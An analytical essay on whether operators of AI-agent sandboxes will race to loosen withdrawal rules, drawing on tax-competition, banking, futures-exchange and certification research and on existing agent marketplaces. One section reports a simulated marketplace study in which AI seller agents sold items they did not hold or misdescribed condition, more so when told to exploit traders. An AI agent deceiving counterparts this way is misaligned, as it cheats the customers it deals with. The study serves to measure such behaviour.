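The standard account of how size affects such competition comes from Kanbur and Keen (1993), in *Jeux Sans Frontieres*. They modelled two countries that tax the same good and differ in population. Shoppers can buy on the other side of the border at a cost that rises with how far away they live, and each government sets the tax that raises the most revenue. Yaşar (2025), in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, restates the model in a form that is easy to compute. If *δ* is the cost of travelling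 the length of a country and *θ* is the small country's population as a fraction of the large one's, the taxes settle at

small country: *δ*(1 + 2*θ*)/3, large country: *δ*(2 + *θ*)/3

Suppose a large country has 100 shoppers, a small one has 25, and *δ* is $4. The small country charges $2 and the large one $3. A quarter of the large country's shoppers cross the border, which doubles the small country's sales to 50. The small country collects $100 and the large one $225.

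*Sensitivity versus size* (Agrawal, Bagh and Mardan, 2025) gives the clearest explanation of why the small country undercuts. If both taxes are close to $3 and the small country's is slightly lower, a ten-cent cut by either government wins or keeps the same 2.5 shoppers, worth about $7 in tax. The small government comes out ahead because it gives up only $2.50 on its own 25 shoppers, while the large one would lose money because it would give up $10 on its 100.

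In the model, the governments can also take turns cutting their taxes. If both start at $6, the most that shoppers will pay, the small government does best by cutting its tax to $3.50. The large one then cuts to $3.75, the small one to about $2.38, and the large one to about $3.19. Each cut is smaller than the last, and the taxes settle at $2 for the small government and $3 for the large one, well above zero.

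An operator's equivalent of a tax is the share of its deployers' earnings that it does not let them take out. A large operator that loosens its rules must do so for all the balances it already holds. Suppose one operator in the game has four times the business of the other, and its creation effect and cost of openness grow in proportion, while the flow of deployers between the two platforms stays the same. The large operator then chooses 0.35 and the small one still chooses 0.8. The small one earns 1.11, more than the 1.02 it would earn if both kept to 0.2, so it gains from the race and has no reason to sign an agreement that ends it. The large one earns about 3.8 instead of 4.1.

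Kanbur and Keen similarly found that the small country loses from any common tax rate between the two that competition produces, whereas both countries gain from a minimum rate in that range. In the example, a common tax of $2.50 would cut the small country's revenue from $100 to $62.50. With a minimum of $2.50, the large country would raise its tax to $3.25, and revenue would rise to about $109 in the small country and $264 in the large one. A minimum tax corresponds to a ceiling on openness that leaves operators free to be stricter.

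The small country gains from the minimum only because its rival responds by raising its own tax. Operators in the invented game never respond to each other, so a ceiling of 0.5 would lower the small operator's profit from 1.11 to about 1.07. Whether small operators would accept a ceiling therefore depends on whether they expect large ones to tighten their rules too.

Agrawal, Bagh and Mardan show that when more than two jurisdictions compete, a small one can set a higher tax than a large one if few people live near its borders and many live near the large one's. Among American counties that tax more than their neighbours, they find that the highest-taxing county is also the most populous in only 16% of cases. By the same logic, a small sandbox for bookkeeping agents could be stricter than a big general marketplace, because its deployers have few other places to take the work.

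Yaşar adds a case in which the good costs less to produce in the small country. In the example, a cost advantage of more than $1.50 would let the small country charge the higher tax and still attract shoppers from across the border. A small operator with unusually good customers might be able to do the same.

### National banks and state lending laws

In 2004, a US regulator exempted some mortgage lenders from a set of rules that still bound their competitors. The change offers an indirect test of how companies respond when some of their rivals can loosen terms.

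Starting in 1999, several states passed laws against predatory lending that, among other things, limited the penalties lenders could charge borrowers who repaid early. On 7 January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, exempted those banks from most such state laws. Other lenders in the same towns still had to obey them. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, compared the two groups before and after the change, using nearly seven million loans that lenders had sold to investors.

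Their main comparison covers states with predatory-lending laws. They subtract the change in other lenders' loans from the change in national banks' loans in the same county and month, so that local swings in house prices or demand cancel out. In a stricter version, they also subtract the same difference for states without such laws, where the exemption should have had no effect.

National banks became about 14 to 15 percentage points more likely than other lenders to include an early-repayment penalty, in a sample where about 30% of loans had one. The penalties also lasted about four months longer, compared with an average of eight months. The effect on penalties was smaller in the stricter comparison but still clear. The banks' new borrowers were also riskier, with credit scores about 41 points lower in the main comparison and about 10 points lower in the stricter one.

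The rivals followed the national banks into riskier lending, in the ways that state law still allowed, rather than concentrating on safe borrowers. In counties where national banks had a larger share of the market, other lenders made 5% more interest-only loans, 6% more adjustable-rate loans and 6% more loans with deferred repayment, where the debt can grow or a large sum falls due at the end. They did not increase early-repayment penalties, which state laws still restricted. These changes were mostly absent in the third of counties where national banks had the smallest share. In the other counties, the complex loans that rivals made were also 5% more likely to default.

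New Century, a subprime lender without the exemption, had warned investors in its annual report for 2004 that national banks might be able to take market share from it because the state laws did not apply to them. In the published version of the study, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), the national banks' rivals attracted borrowers to riskier and more profitable contracts with teaser rates, which are low at first and rise later.

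In one respect, the result fits Kanbur and Keen's model better than the invented game. These lenders changed their terms after their rivals did, and did so where those rivals were strongest, while an operator in the game chooses the same openness whatever its rivals do. If sandbox operators behave like these lenders, the game understates how far one operator's decision spreads.

Conversion rules have several settings, so a law or agreement that capped only the convertible share would leave operators free to compete with faster payment, better exchange rates or weaker identity checks. The rival mortgage lenders responded in a similar way, increasing their use of unregulated loan terms right after the exemption.

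Di Maggio and colleagues think the national banks behaved this way partly because they could pass on the risk. After the exemption, these banks became 5% more likely to sell their mortgages to investors, who then bore the losses from defaults. In the game, passing on risk lowers *k*. If a sandbox operator could push a fifth of its fraud losses onto payment companies or customers, *k* would drop from 1 to 0.8, and the operator would choose full openness instead of an openness of 0.8.

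The evidence that rivals followed is weaker than the evidence on the national banks themselves, because national banks' market shares were not randomly assigned. Counties where they were strong differed in other ways, such as having smaller populations. To account for this, the study matches similar counties and controls for later house-price movements, and the result holds up.

*The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements* (Whalen, 2004), a study from the OCC itself, found contrary evidence in how bank shares reacted to news of the exemption. There was no strong sign that investors expected it to put state banks at a significant disadvantage, and shares in smaller state banking companies tended to do slightly better than expected. The OCC had an interest in that finding, and share prices reflect what investors expected at the time, not what lenders later did. Still, if investors had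 expected diversion to be as costly as in the game, where an operator that doesn't respond loses about a third of its profit, state banks' shares should have fallen.

Di Maggio and colleagues estimate that the exemption explains only about a tenth of the rise in early-repayment penalties and similar features, so most of the loosening in those years had other causes. The original push also came from a regulator, whereas an operator competing with other sandboxes would have to start loosening its rules on its own.

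### Why a race might not start

Other areas of regulation provide fewer examples of rivals matching each other's looser rules. In *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, Radaelli reviews studies of tax, welfare, environmental and other rules and finds little evidence that firms choose locations for their lax rules or that governments keep cutting standards in response to one another. One survey concluded that environmental regulation made no significant difference to where firms invested. A study of insurance and road haulage in France and Germany found minimal competition between national rules, even though European Union countries have to accept each other's standards in many industries.

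Part of the explanation is that rules are hard to compare. A company cannot choose between two countries on tax rates alone if the countries differ in how they define taxable income and enforce the rules. Radaelli points out the paradox that tax competition should become stronger once countries have harmonised most of their tax systems, because companies then have only the rates to compare. Conversion rules are currently about as hard to compare as tax systems that have not been harmonised. A common format for publishing them would help deployers, but it would also make the loosest operator easier to spot, which would raise *b*.

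Some of the other restraints look weaker for sandboxes. Agents are much cheaper to move than factories. Operators would also probably react faster than governments once deployers began to move in large numbers, because an operator can rewrite its terms in an afternoon, while a legislature may need years to change a standard.

There is little sign that they have begun, since hardly any of the agents Xiong and colleagues counted declared a registration on a second network. If *b* is close to zero, operators acting alone choose almost the same openness as they would jointly. The remaining problem is then the harm to outsiders, which operators don't take into account in either case.

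## What makes some operators keep strict rules

In the operators' game, deployers care only about how much money they can take out, and the agents' customers are not included. A customer that might be cheated has a reason to prefer a platform with strict rules, and deployers need to be where the customers are. An operator can therefore gain business from strict rules as well as lose it.

### How often agents break their promises

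How much customers would value checks depends on how agents behave without them. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 AI agents buy, sell and haggle on behalf of users. They ran three of these markets for 30 simulated days, each on a different language model. They then switched 20 agents in each market to the model being tested and ran the markets for another week. They tested five models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, each under three sets of instructions.

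The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. But of the 916 deals that tested sellers agreed to, 141 (15.4%) went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated. The rate ranged from 13.1% for the best model to 19.7% for the worst. The most common fault was promising one item to several buyers. Giving sellers sales targets with deadlines raised the number of attempts to do this from 71 to 107.

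Among agents instructed to exploit other traders, the rate rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. A tested agent's average earnings rose from $20 a week to $33, mostly from selling things it had never held. Wang and colleagues then recalculated earnings, assuming that any inspection reveals these problems and that the buyer refuses the item. Under that assumption, agents told to cheat earned only slightly more ($18.18) than agents given ordinary instructions ($17.65).

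That assumption matters a lot. In 137 of the 141 bad deals made under ordinary instructions, the buyer's agent had inspected the item, but the simulated inspection returned only the quality stored with the listing, and the sale went ahead. An operator with its own record of who owns what could offer a much better check. It could also reserve an item as soon as the seller accepts an offer, which the simulated platform deliberately did not do.

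The experiment shows a problem worth paying to avoid, but it doesn't show that customers would pay, because the agents never had a choice between a strict platform and a lax one. This kind of check also doesn't restrict conversion, since an operator could inspect every sale and still let honest deployers withdraw everything they earn.

### Deposits that traders are willing to pay

Futures exchanges offer a closer parallel to conversion rules because they hold their customers' money. A futures contract commits two parties to a trade at a later date. The exchange guarantees the trade to both parties and requires a deposit, called margin, in case one fails to pay. Similarly, a sandbox operator that holds half of an agent's $400 monthly earnings for 30 days before allowing withdrawal has up to $200 to repay a customer the agent cheats.

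In *Competition Among Exchanges* (2001), Santos and Scheinkman ask whether competition drives such deposits too low. Traders in their model differ in how likely they are to suffer a loss that leaves them unable to pay. Exchanges compete on the size of the deposit and on how much a winning trader receives for each unit promised, which is less than the full unit because the exchange has to cover defaults.

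Suppose an exchange can see how risky each trader is. If it sets the deposit too low, more traders default and the winners receive less. If it sets the deposit too high, unlucky traders lose more than the extra security is worth to the winners. Either mistake lets a new exchange offer better terms and take the business. Competition therefore leads to the deposit that suits the traders best, and a planner under the same constraints would choose the same one.

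A monopolist would demand a smaller deposit than competing exchanges would, and in the model it demands none. It profits by paying winners less, which leads traders to take smaller positions. Smaller positions make default less tempting, so the monopolist doesn't need deposits. In the operators' game, however, operators that choose their rules jointly are stricter than operators that compete. The results differ because traders bear the cost of defaults on an exchange, so an exchange that cuts its deposit too far makes its own product worse.

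If exchanges cannot tell who is risky, the outcome depends on how heavily the law punishes default. When punishment is heavy, risky traders want to join the safe traders' exchange for its higher payouts. That exchange keeps them out by raising its deposit above what its own members need. When punishment is light, safe traders are tempted to move to the risky traders' exchange, where the low deposit lets them take bigger positions. That exchange then cuts its deposit further, which lowers its payout, until the safe traders stay away. In a numerical example, its deposit falls from 29% of a position to 26% and its payout from 94% of the promised amount to 90%. For punishments in between, the outcome is the same as if exchanges could tell who is risky.

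For now, agents probably fit the case of light punishment, because a deployer that can easily replace its agent's identity and reputation loses little by defaulting. Registering agents to a legal owner would increase that loss. In the model, though, the law of the whole economy sets the punishment, so no single exchange can change it.

Real exchanges lose some business when they raise margins. Hardouvelis and Kim, whose study of metal futures Santos and Scheinkman cite, estimated that raising margins by 10% reduces a contract's trading volume by 1.4% and increases volume in comparable contracts by 1.8%. When the New York exchange COMEX more than tripled its copper margins in 1965, daily trading fell by over two thirds.

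Exchanges in Osaka and Singapore both offered futures on the Nikkei index of Japanese shares. Osaka had more than 90% of the market at the end of 1990, then raised its margins repeatedly while Singapore mostly cut its own. By December 1993, Osaka required a margin of 30% of a contract's value and Singapore required 15%. Singapore had by then won back 30% of the trade.

Traders have also paid for safety. From October 1979 the Chicago Board of Trade limited positions and took other steps against Bunker and Herbert Hunt, brothers who were buying silver futures on a huge scale. The Hunts moved most of their trading to COMEX in New York, where sellers then had to worry that the brothers would default. The gap between New York and Chicago prices widened as the Hunts' finances worsened and narrowed on good news about them. It grew mainly towards the end, when the Hunts were clearly in financial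 trouble, so Chicago lost their business well before prices reflected the value other traders placed on its caution.

Deployers can use several platforms, whereas each trader in the model uses only one exchange. Santos and Scheinkman report that a weaker form of the result holds if traders can use several. In that case, an exchange that undercuts the incumbent can profit for a while, but it loses money once the incumbent has closed.

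A bigger limit for sandboxes is that a deposit is useful only while a customer might still claim on it. Competition could therefore sustain a 30-day delay on withdrawals, but it gives an operator no reason to permanently cap the share of earnings that can leave the sandbox, even though a permanent cap does more to insulate the wider economy.

### New agents and tough platforms

Customers can also infer something about an agent from the rules of the platform that admits it. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, study owners of an idea or product who choose a certifier and then have to persuade users. A certifier that favours the owner less is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades users more.

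Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005) set out the core of the model in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. A user who adopts the product gains *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* is the product's apparent strength, which everyone knows, *b* is its hidden quality, which only the certifier can discover, and *c* is whatever the owner concedes to users, such as a cheaper licence. The certifier approves the product if the user's gain plus *α* times the owner's profit is at least zero, so a high *α* means a certifier friendly to the owner. Users know this and adopt an approved product only if they expect to gain from it.

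In a sandbox, the deployer plays the owner and the operator plays the certifier. In an invented case with no concessions, *b* is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, and the deployer gains 8 if customers hire its agent. A lenient operator has an *α* of 1 and a strict one has an *α* of 0.5. One deployer has a good record (*a* = −1) and the other is unknown (*a* = −5).

| Deployer | Platform | Chance of admission | Customer's expected gain from hiring an admitted agent | Result |
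|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good record | Lenient | 85% | 0.5 | Hired |
| Good record | Strict | 65% | 2.5 | Hired |
| Unknown | Lenient | 65% | −1.5 | Not hired |
| Unknown | Strict | 45% | 0.5 | Hired |

A deployer with a good record picks the lenient platform because it is more likely to be admitted there. An unknown deployer needs the strict platform, because customers would expect to lose by hiring it on the lenient one. By this logic, strict operators attract newcomers and lose them once they are established. Most deployers are in effect newcomers at present, since customers learn very little from reviews that anyone can buy. Portable credentials would raise *a* for honest deployers and so reduce their need for a strict platform.

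A deployer can attract customers with a discount instead of joining a strict platform. If the unknown deployer cut its price by 1.5, from 8 to 6.5, customers on the lenient platform would break even. The deployer could then expect about 4.2 there (65% of 6.5), compared with 3.6 on the strict platform (45% of 8). Chiao and colleagues note that when the only concession is a lower price, the best certifier for the owner is one that weighs both sides equally. Strictness is worth more when no discount could cover the risk. The bookkeeper's invoice agent, for example, might charge a few dollars to handle payments worth thousands, and customers would be unlikely to trust it just because of a low price.

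Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 60 standard-setting bodies, mostly in computing and telecommunications. These bodies endorse technical standards that often rely on companies' patents. The researchers scored each body from 0 to 4 on how far it favours the patent holders, with one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by majority vote and being recently founded. They compared the score with the concessions each body required, such as free licences and binding dispute resolution.

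As the theory predicts, friendlier bodies demanded less, with a correlation of −0.53. Bodies that insisted on free licences averaged 0.6 on the friendliness score, and the others averaged 1.6. The theory also predicts a weaker relationship where companies have few bodies to choose from. In fields with many bodies, three of the score's four components were statistically significant predictors of concessions, and in fields with few bodies none was. But the combined score was significant in both groups, and each group had fewer than 30 bodies.

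The prediction that weaker offerings go to tougher certifiers matters most for new agents, but it has less support. Chiao and colleagues treated standards in mature fields as stronger and found that standards bodies in those fields averaged 1.7 on friendliness, compared with 1.1 elsewhere. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Their regression table also gives the relationship a negative sign, although the text calls it positive.

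Deployers could also try the strict platform first and fall back on a lax one. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole find conditions under which sellers apply to a demanding certifier that does not disclose rejections, then try a less demanding one if it rejects them. A lax sandbox would then fill up with agents that strict ones had turned away, and its customers could not tell which agents those were. Strict operators could prevent this by publishing their refusals, though that might deter honest newcomers as well.

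### When the average agent matters

Customers that cannot judge individual agents may judge them by the platform's average. *Regulatory Competition in Capital Standards with Selection Effects among Banks* (Haufler and Maier, 2017) models a similar situation with two countries that each set how much of its own money a bank must put into its lending. Some banks pick and monitor borrowers better than others, but borrowers can see only which country a bank comes from. Taxpayers insure the deposits, which makes deposits an especially good deal for weak banks, since these often fail and leave taxpayers to repay savers. Under a capital requirement, banks must replace some deposits with their own money, and the weakest banks close.

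Borrowers will then pay more for a loan from the stricter country. A borrower spends a fixed cost *c*, sells its product for *P* if the project succeeds and repays *R* to the bank. If a share *q* of that country's loans succeed, competition between borrowers sets

*R* = *P* − *c*/*q*

In the model, two thirds of loans succeed if every bank stays open, and 80% succeed if the worst two fifths of banks close. With *P* at 1.50 and *c* at 0.20, the closures would raise *R* from 1.20 to 1.25. If borrowers lose enough when a project fails, a small capital requirement increases the total profits of a country's banks even if the neighbouring country has none.

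Haufler and Maier also show that governments can set stricter requirements than they would jointly choose, which they call a race to the top. This result depends on harm to the neighbouring country as well as on a better pool of banks. Once requirements are substantial, tightening them further shifts lending abroad and draws weaker banks into the neighbour's market. The neighbour's banks gain, but its taxpayers insure more bad loans, and consumers in both countries lose because firms get less credit and produce less. If governments give equal weight to banks, taxpayers and consumers, the harm to the neighbour outweighs the gain, and each government sets its requirement too high because it ignores that harm. If governments cared only about bank profits, requirements in the same model would be too low.

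A sandbox operator resembles a government that cares only about profits. Some strictness can be profitable because customers value a better pool of agents, but competing operators would still set laxer rules than they would if they chose together. An operator that promised to refund cheated customers would have a stronger reason to be strict because it would bear losses itself, much like a government that insures deposits.

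The model also suggests that when one country tightens its rules, some bad agents move to its neighbour. In one simulation, a country that gives taxpayers' losses double weight raises its requirement from 34% to 53%. The expected cost to its taxpayers falls from 0.325 to 0.172, while the cost to the neighbour's taxpayers rises from 0.325 to 0.342, an increase equal to about a ninth of the reduction. Software moves more easily than banking, so a sandbox that expels fraudulent agents might shift a larger share of the problem to other sandboxes.

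Haufler and Maier point to Switzerland as evidence that strict rules need not drive business away. Switzerland requires more capital of its largest banks than the international minimum, yet Swiss banks' share of European lending grew from less than 4% in 2008 to 6.5% in 2015. These figures fit the theory but don't test it, since much else changed in European banking in those years. Other studies they cite found that multinational banks shifted business towards countries with looser rules.

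### Copying the common rule

Some operators may keep moderately strict rules because other operators have them. Magnuson (2020), in *The Race to the Middle*, argues that American states often copy each other's laws instead of trying to outdo them. A state that adopts a common law can see how it has worked elsewhere. Companies prefer rules they already know, and they save money when states have the same rules. A state with an unusual law is also more likely to provoke the federal government into overriding it.

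In one of Magnuson's examples, 39 states had requirements or goals for the share of electricity from renewable sources in 2020, up from two states 25 years earlier. Familiarity can also preserve a poor choice. Start-up investors usually insist on a standard type of corporation, although tax scholars have calculated that another legal form could raise their returns by more than 5%.

All four pressures could apply to sandboxes. A new operator could copy conversion terms that have already survived a few fraud attempts. Deployers with agents on several platforms would find identical terms easier to manage, and an operator with ordinary rules would be less likely to attract a regulator's attention. Magnuson illustrates the argument with a game whose payoffs make copying the best choice whatever the other state does. The payoffs are invented, so the game shows how convergence could happen but not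 how strong the pressures toward it are.

In this theory, states converge on whatever rule is already common, good or bad. If other early operators follow OKX in letting agents hold stablecoins, an open rule will be common and deployers will find a strict operator unfamiliar. If the first large sandboxes hold earnings for a month, later ones may do the same without much thought. The early operators' choices could therefore matter long after their market shares have shrunk.

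### Harm outside the market

All of these forces except copying depend on customers who expect to lose money and can tell which platform reduces the loss. Suppose a check costs an operator $1 per deal. If it saves the customer an expected $3, the customer will pay enough to cover it, and the operator can introduce it without waiting for its rivals. If it saves the $3 for someone outside the market instead, nobody in the market pays for the check, and the operator loses $1 on every deal.

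Some rules protect both customers and outsiders. A month's delay on withdrawals, for example, gives customers time to complain and police time to freeze stolen money. Other rules can make harm to outsiders worse, because a platform that strictly protects its customers from cheating could also be a safer place to buy harmful services. Escrow, inspections and honest ratings help a firm that orders fake reviews get them as promised.

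The British bank Barings, which collapsed in 1995, was among the firms that moved Nikkei trading to Singapore. Its trader Nicholas Leeson built up huge losses there and hid them from London. Barings told the Singapore exchange that an opposite position in Osaka offset its risk, and the exchange did not check with Osaka as it normally would. Barings' deposits still gave the exchange ample funds to close out the positions. The losses fell on the bank's shareholders, creditors and employees. Santos and Scheinkman cite this as evidence that the exchange's standards held up. The standards protected the other traders, but the bank's creditors and employees had no say in the margin that Singapore charged.

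Customers also can't favor a platform for protecting them from a danger they don't see. In the kind of crash Hadfield and Koh fear, each customer could check its own agent thoroughly, find nothing wrong and still be exposed because so many others were running copies of it. No platform would gain customers by guarding against this risk until a crash had made it obvious.

The exchange model leaves out shocks that hit all traders together. Santos and Scheinkman discuss one such shock, the stock market crash of October 1987. According to the economist Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve avoided a systemic crisis then by shifting risk from the exchanges' clearing houses to large banks. Santos and Scheinkman accept that if central banks have to step in after extreme events, it may be desirable for someone other than the exchanges to set the standards.

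## Platforms that already compete on payout and listing terms

A race toward openness has three separate parts: operators loosen their terms, participants move because of it, and harm follows. Private platforms are a better place to look for these than governments, because platforms depend on fees and can change their rules quickly. AI agent marketplaces are the closest comparison, but most of them have no limit on conversion to loosen.

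### OKX and its smaller rivals

OKX's marketplace has one section where developers list agents and prices, and another where people and agents post jobs. The Block reports that the marketplace pays in the dollar stablecoins USDT and USDG, and that each agent builds a single reputation across all its work. In the jobs section, agents can post tasks, do them, or vote on disputes. Voters submit sealed votes and reveal them later, so they cannot copy each other. The agents identify themselves through the ERC-8004 registration standard. Xiong and colleagues found that fake reputations under this standard cost pennies on other blockchains.

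Castro (2026) reported in *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* that 50 providers had tested OKX's marketplace before it opened on 30 June, and that escrow and dispute resolution were still to come. OKX is also spending money to attract deployers. HackQuest's *OKX.AI Genesis Hackathon* offers $100,000 in prizes for building agents for the marketplace, though each agent must pass OKX's internal review.

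Smaller sites appeared in early 2026 alongside OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Claw Earn's *Agent Guide* describes a job board open to anyone with a funded crypto wallet. *Clawlancer Marketplace*, by coopergwrenn, gives agents instructions for finding and claiming small jobs on the Clawlancer site. Don's *ClawGig* presents a site where agents compete for freelance work, and JustPayAI's *AI agent marketplace & payments* describes a service where agents hire each other.

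Two other venues are stricter. Claw Affiliate's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover agents that earn commissions from advertisers, and Circle's *Agent Marketplace* is a curated catalogue of services that agents can buy.

| Marketplace | Currency | How earnings leave | Platform's cut | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKX | USDT or USDG | Withdrawal terms not stated at launch | Not stated at launch | Review of each agent; no owner check stated |
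| Claw Earn | USDC | A contract pays the worker, and no administrator can pause it | 10% | None |
| Clawlancer | USDC | Automatic release if the buyer raises no dispute within 24 hours | 5% | None; agents can register themselves |
| ClawGig | USDC | From escrow; withdrawal terms not stated | 10% | Not stated |
| JustPayAI | USDC | On request | 3% | Not stated; requires a deposit of at least 1 USDC from a personal wallet |
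| Claw Affiliate | USDC | After checks on the result; the platform can withhold or reverse payment | On a separate price list | Full check on the deployer; invitation only |
| Circle | USDC | Payment to the seller for each call | Not stated | Continuous sanctions checks on the seller's wallet |

None of these terms permanently caps the share of earnings an agent can withdraw. In the invented sandbox, the bookkeeper's agent earned $400 and could withdraw $150. For the same work it would receive $360 on Claw Earn, $380 on Clawlancer and $388 on JustPayAI, all in an outside asset. In the deployer's formula, *c* is already between 0.9 and 0.97 on these sites, so they have little room to compete on it.

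Claw Earn restricts withdrawals for some buyers. If a buyer with a short track record rejects a piece of work, the site locks 70% of the refund until the buyer approves other jobs worth at least twice the locked amount, from at least three different workers. On a $100 job with a 10% fee, the site would lock $63 of the $90 refund until the buyer had approved $126 of further work. The rule protects workers from buyers who take the work and then refuse to pay.

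Terms can also be unclear. coopergwrenn's instructions contradict themselves on whether an agent needs its own wallet to claim jobs on Clawlancer. One passage says it doesn't, but another says an agent that registers without a wallet can't claim jobs until it adds one. Claw Affiliate calls payments final once released but reserves the right to reverse them for fraud. The security scan on ClawHub's *USDC Escrow* flagged a payment tool for agents as suspicious because its description advertised "trustless" escrow while the service's own server controlled the money. A deployer comparing only fees would miss that risk, which belongs in *q*, the chance that the operator honours balances.

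### Competition on fees

The sites advertise against each other on price. Don called ClawGig's 10% cut "the lowest fee in freelancing". Abba Baba, another agent marketplace, takes 2%, and AI Work Market, which supplies escrow to other marketplaces, advertises its 1% fee as the lowest of any. KlawWorker, where agents hire humans, charges no platform fee. Claw Exchange takes 3% of sales and waived its listing fee until 1 April 2026 as a promotion.

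There seems to be no documented case of an agent marketplace loosening its terms in response to another. Different prices at sites that opened within months of each other don't show that any of them undercut a rival. Clawlancer compares its 5% fee with the 20% charged by Fiverr and Upwork, where most freelancers are human, and ClawGig's builder started the site after hiring people on Upwork.

In the clearest recorded change to payout terms, a platform stopped offering paid work. AI Engineering's *Clawdbot Evolves* described the launch of ClawTasks, where agents earned USDC and put down 10% of a job's reward as a deposit. By 7 February 2026, the site offered only unpaid tasks, according to StartClaw's *ClawTasks quick start* (2026). StartClaw gives no reason for the change, and ClawTasks is a single small site.

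Abba Baba comes closest to a sealed sandbox. New agents work on a test network, where the money is not real, and an agent that reaches a set score can start trading in real USDC. It keeps its score but not its test history. The operator uses the closed market to screen agents for the open one, so an agent that has passed faces no further limit on conversion.

The stricter operators' reasons fit the previous section's account of when strictness is profitable. Claw Affiliate's advertisers pay for results such as a completed sale, so fake results cost them money directly, and an identity check on deployers is part of what they are buying. Circle's sanctions checks mainly protect outsiders, so Circle probably runs them more because of its legal duties as the issuer of USDC than because of competition.

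### Whether deployers have moved

Nobody appears to have counted deployers moving between these sites. Demand looks too low for terms to matter much. In May, the first open tasks on Claw Earn were repeated offers to pay for bringing the site new customers. Castro also mentions Virtuals Protocol, an earlier crypto marketplace for agents, whose token lost about 86% of its price after January 2025 as usage declined.

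The documentation gives a rough idea of what a move would cost. Circle's *Agent wallet fees* lists a 0.02% fee for swapping tokens, or about seven cents on $360. Deposits are a bigger burden. Claw Earn requires a worker to deposit 30% of the job's value on its first job, 20% on the next two, and 10% after that. An established worker that moved to a site with the same rule would tie up $30 instead of $10 on its first $100 job. It would get the deposit back for good work, so the rule mainly discourages deployers that are short of cash or plan to cheat.

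Platforms may soon be easier to compare, because OKX has joined the Ethereum Foundation and others in writing a common format for agent jobs. In Ethereum's *ERC-8183*, every job goes through the same states, from open to funded to completed, and the contract pays the worker after deducting an optional platform fee. If many sites adopt it, the fee will be one of the few remaining differences between them, as tax rates are in Radaelli's paradox.

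Harm is also hard to trace to competition. The operators of these sites never had stricter terms to abandon, so a fraud on one of them would result from terms that were loose from the start. Early operators seem to have copied a common rule, payment in stablecoins, as Magnuson's theory would predict.

### How a platform's other rules change what agents earn

A generous withdrawal rule is worth less if the platform's other rules lower pay. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* tests this with AI-Work, a simulated freelance site first released in December 2025 and later revised.

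In each round, the site posts jobs with budgets. An agent either bids on some of them or spends the round training. Training closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's skill and perfection, so a skill of 0.5 becomes 0.55. Nobody can observe skill directly. Clients see a public reputation, which depends on past performance and gives more weight to recent work. In the standard set-up they rank bids by

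*U* = *q*^0.6 × *x*^−0.4

where *q* is here the agent's reputation, from 0 to 1, and *x* is its bid as a fraction of the budget. The simulation adds some random variation to the rankings and limits how many jobs an agent can take at once.

The formula gives an estimate of the pay an agent loses when it moves to a site where its reputation is lower. Suppose an agent has a reputation of 0.8 and wins work by bidding the full budget. If it moves to a site where it starts at 0.6, it has to bid about 65% of the budget to rank as high as before, so its pay drops by about a third until its reputation recovers. Three rounds at that discount would cost it roughly one round's pay. These figures are calculated from the formula, not observed in the experiment, where agents never choose between sites.

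In the main comparison, eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed in the same market for 100 rounds, with 16 jobs per round and at most three per agent. The most successful model, GPT-OSS-120B, took 15% of the market with winning bids that averaged 55% of the budget. GPT-5 came second with 14.2% and bid 74%.

The researchers then changed the site's rules to compare sealed bidding, where agents did not learn what others had been paid, with open bidding, where they saw the previous round's winning prices and undercut them. Late in the runs, winning bids averaged 71% of the budget under sealed bidding and 61% under open bidding. Pay fell in every variant of the simulation, and the researchers cite a study of human freelance sites that also found that open auctions lower wages.

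That is a fall of about 14%. If an operator raised its convertible share from 60% to 70% and introduced open bidding at the same time, a deployer with no use for leftover credits would gain almost nothing. A deployer that earned 100 before the change could withdraw 60. Afterwards it would earn about 86 and could withdraw about 60.1. An operator could therefore advertise the looser rule while offsetting the gain with lower pay.

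The researchers also replaced fixed fees with pay proportional to the quality of the work. The average benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale, and this result also held in every variant. Agents generally trained more, though how much more depended on how the reputation system worked. A site with rules like this could attract customers, and therefore deployers, without changing conversion.

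Concentration depended on how many jobs an agent could take at once and how varied the jobs were. The researchers did not trace it to the bidding or contract rules. They used 100 agents that acted at random and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when they drew on 64 different skills. Since software can be copied, an agent with a top reputation could take most of the work in a narrow market. The operator would then have a strong reason to give that agent's deployer whatever withdrawal terms it asked for.

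The researchers suggest that perfect checks on the quality of work would make reputation redundant, so agents would compete on price alone. If they are right, an operator that inspects everything might please customers but reduce what its deployers earn.

### Payouts on Roblox and Fortnite

Game platforms have already loosened their payout terms within months of each other. Roblox raised its standard cash-out rate by 9% in September 2025. Later that month, Epic Games announced that people who build worlds inside its game Fortnite would be able to sell items in them. Epic had previously paid these creators from a pool of 40% of Fortnite's net revenue, divided according to how much people played in each world.

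Under the new offer, creators would receive the full value of the V-Bucks, Fortnite's currency, that players spent on their items until the end of 2026, and half the value after that. Epic calculates this value after deducting app store and console maker fees, which averaged 26%, so creators would get about 74 cents of each dollar players spent at first and 37 cents later.

On Roblox's website in 2025, a player could buy 1,000 Robux for about $10. A creator who sold an item for 1,000 Robux kept 70% and could cash that out for $2.66, up from $2.45 before the September increase. The creator therefore received about 27% of what the player paid. By June 2026, Roblox was paying a higher rate for certain spending by American adults. At that rate, the same sale would bring $3.78, or about 38%, which is close to Epic's normal share.

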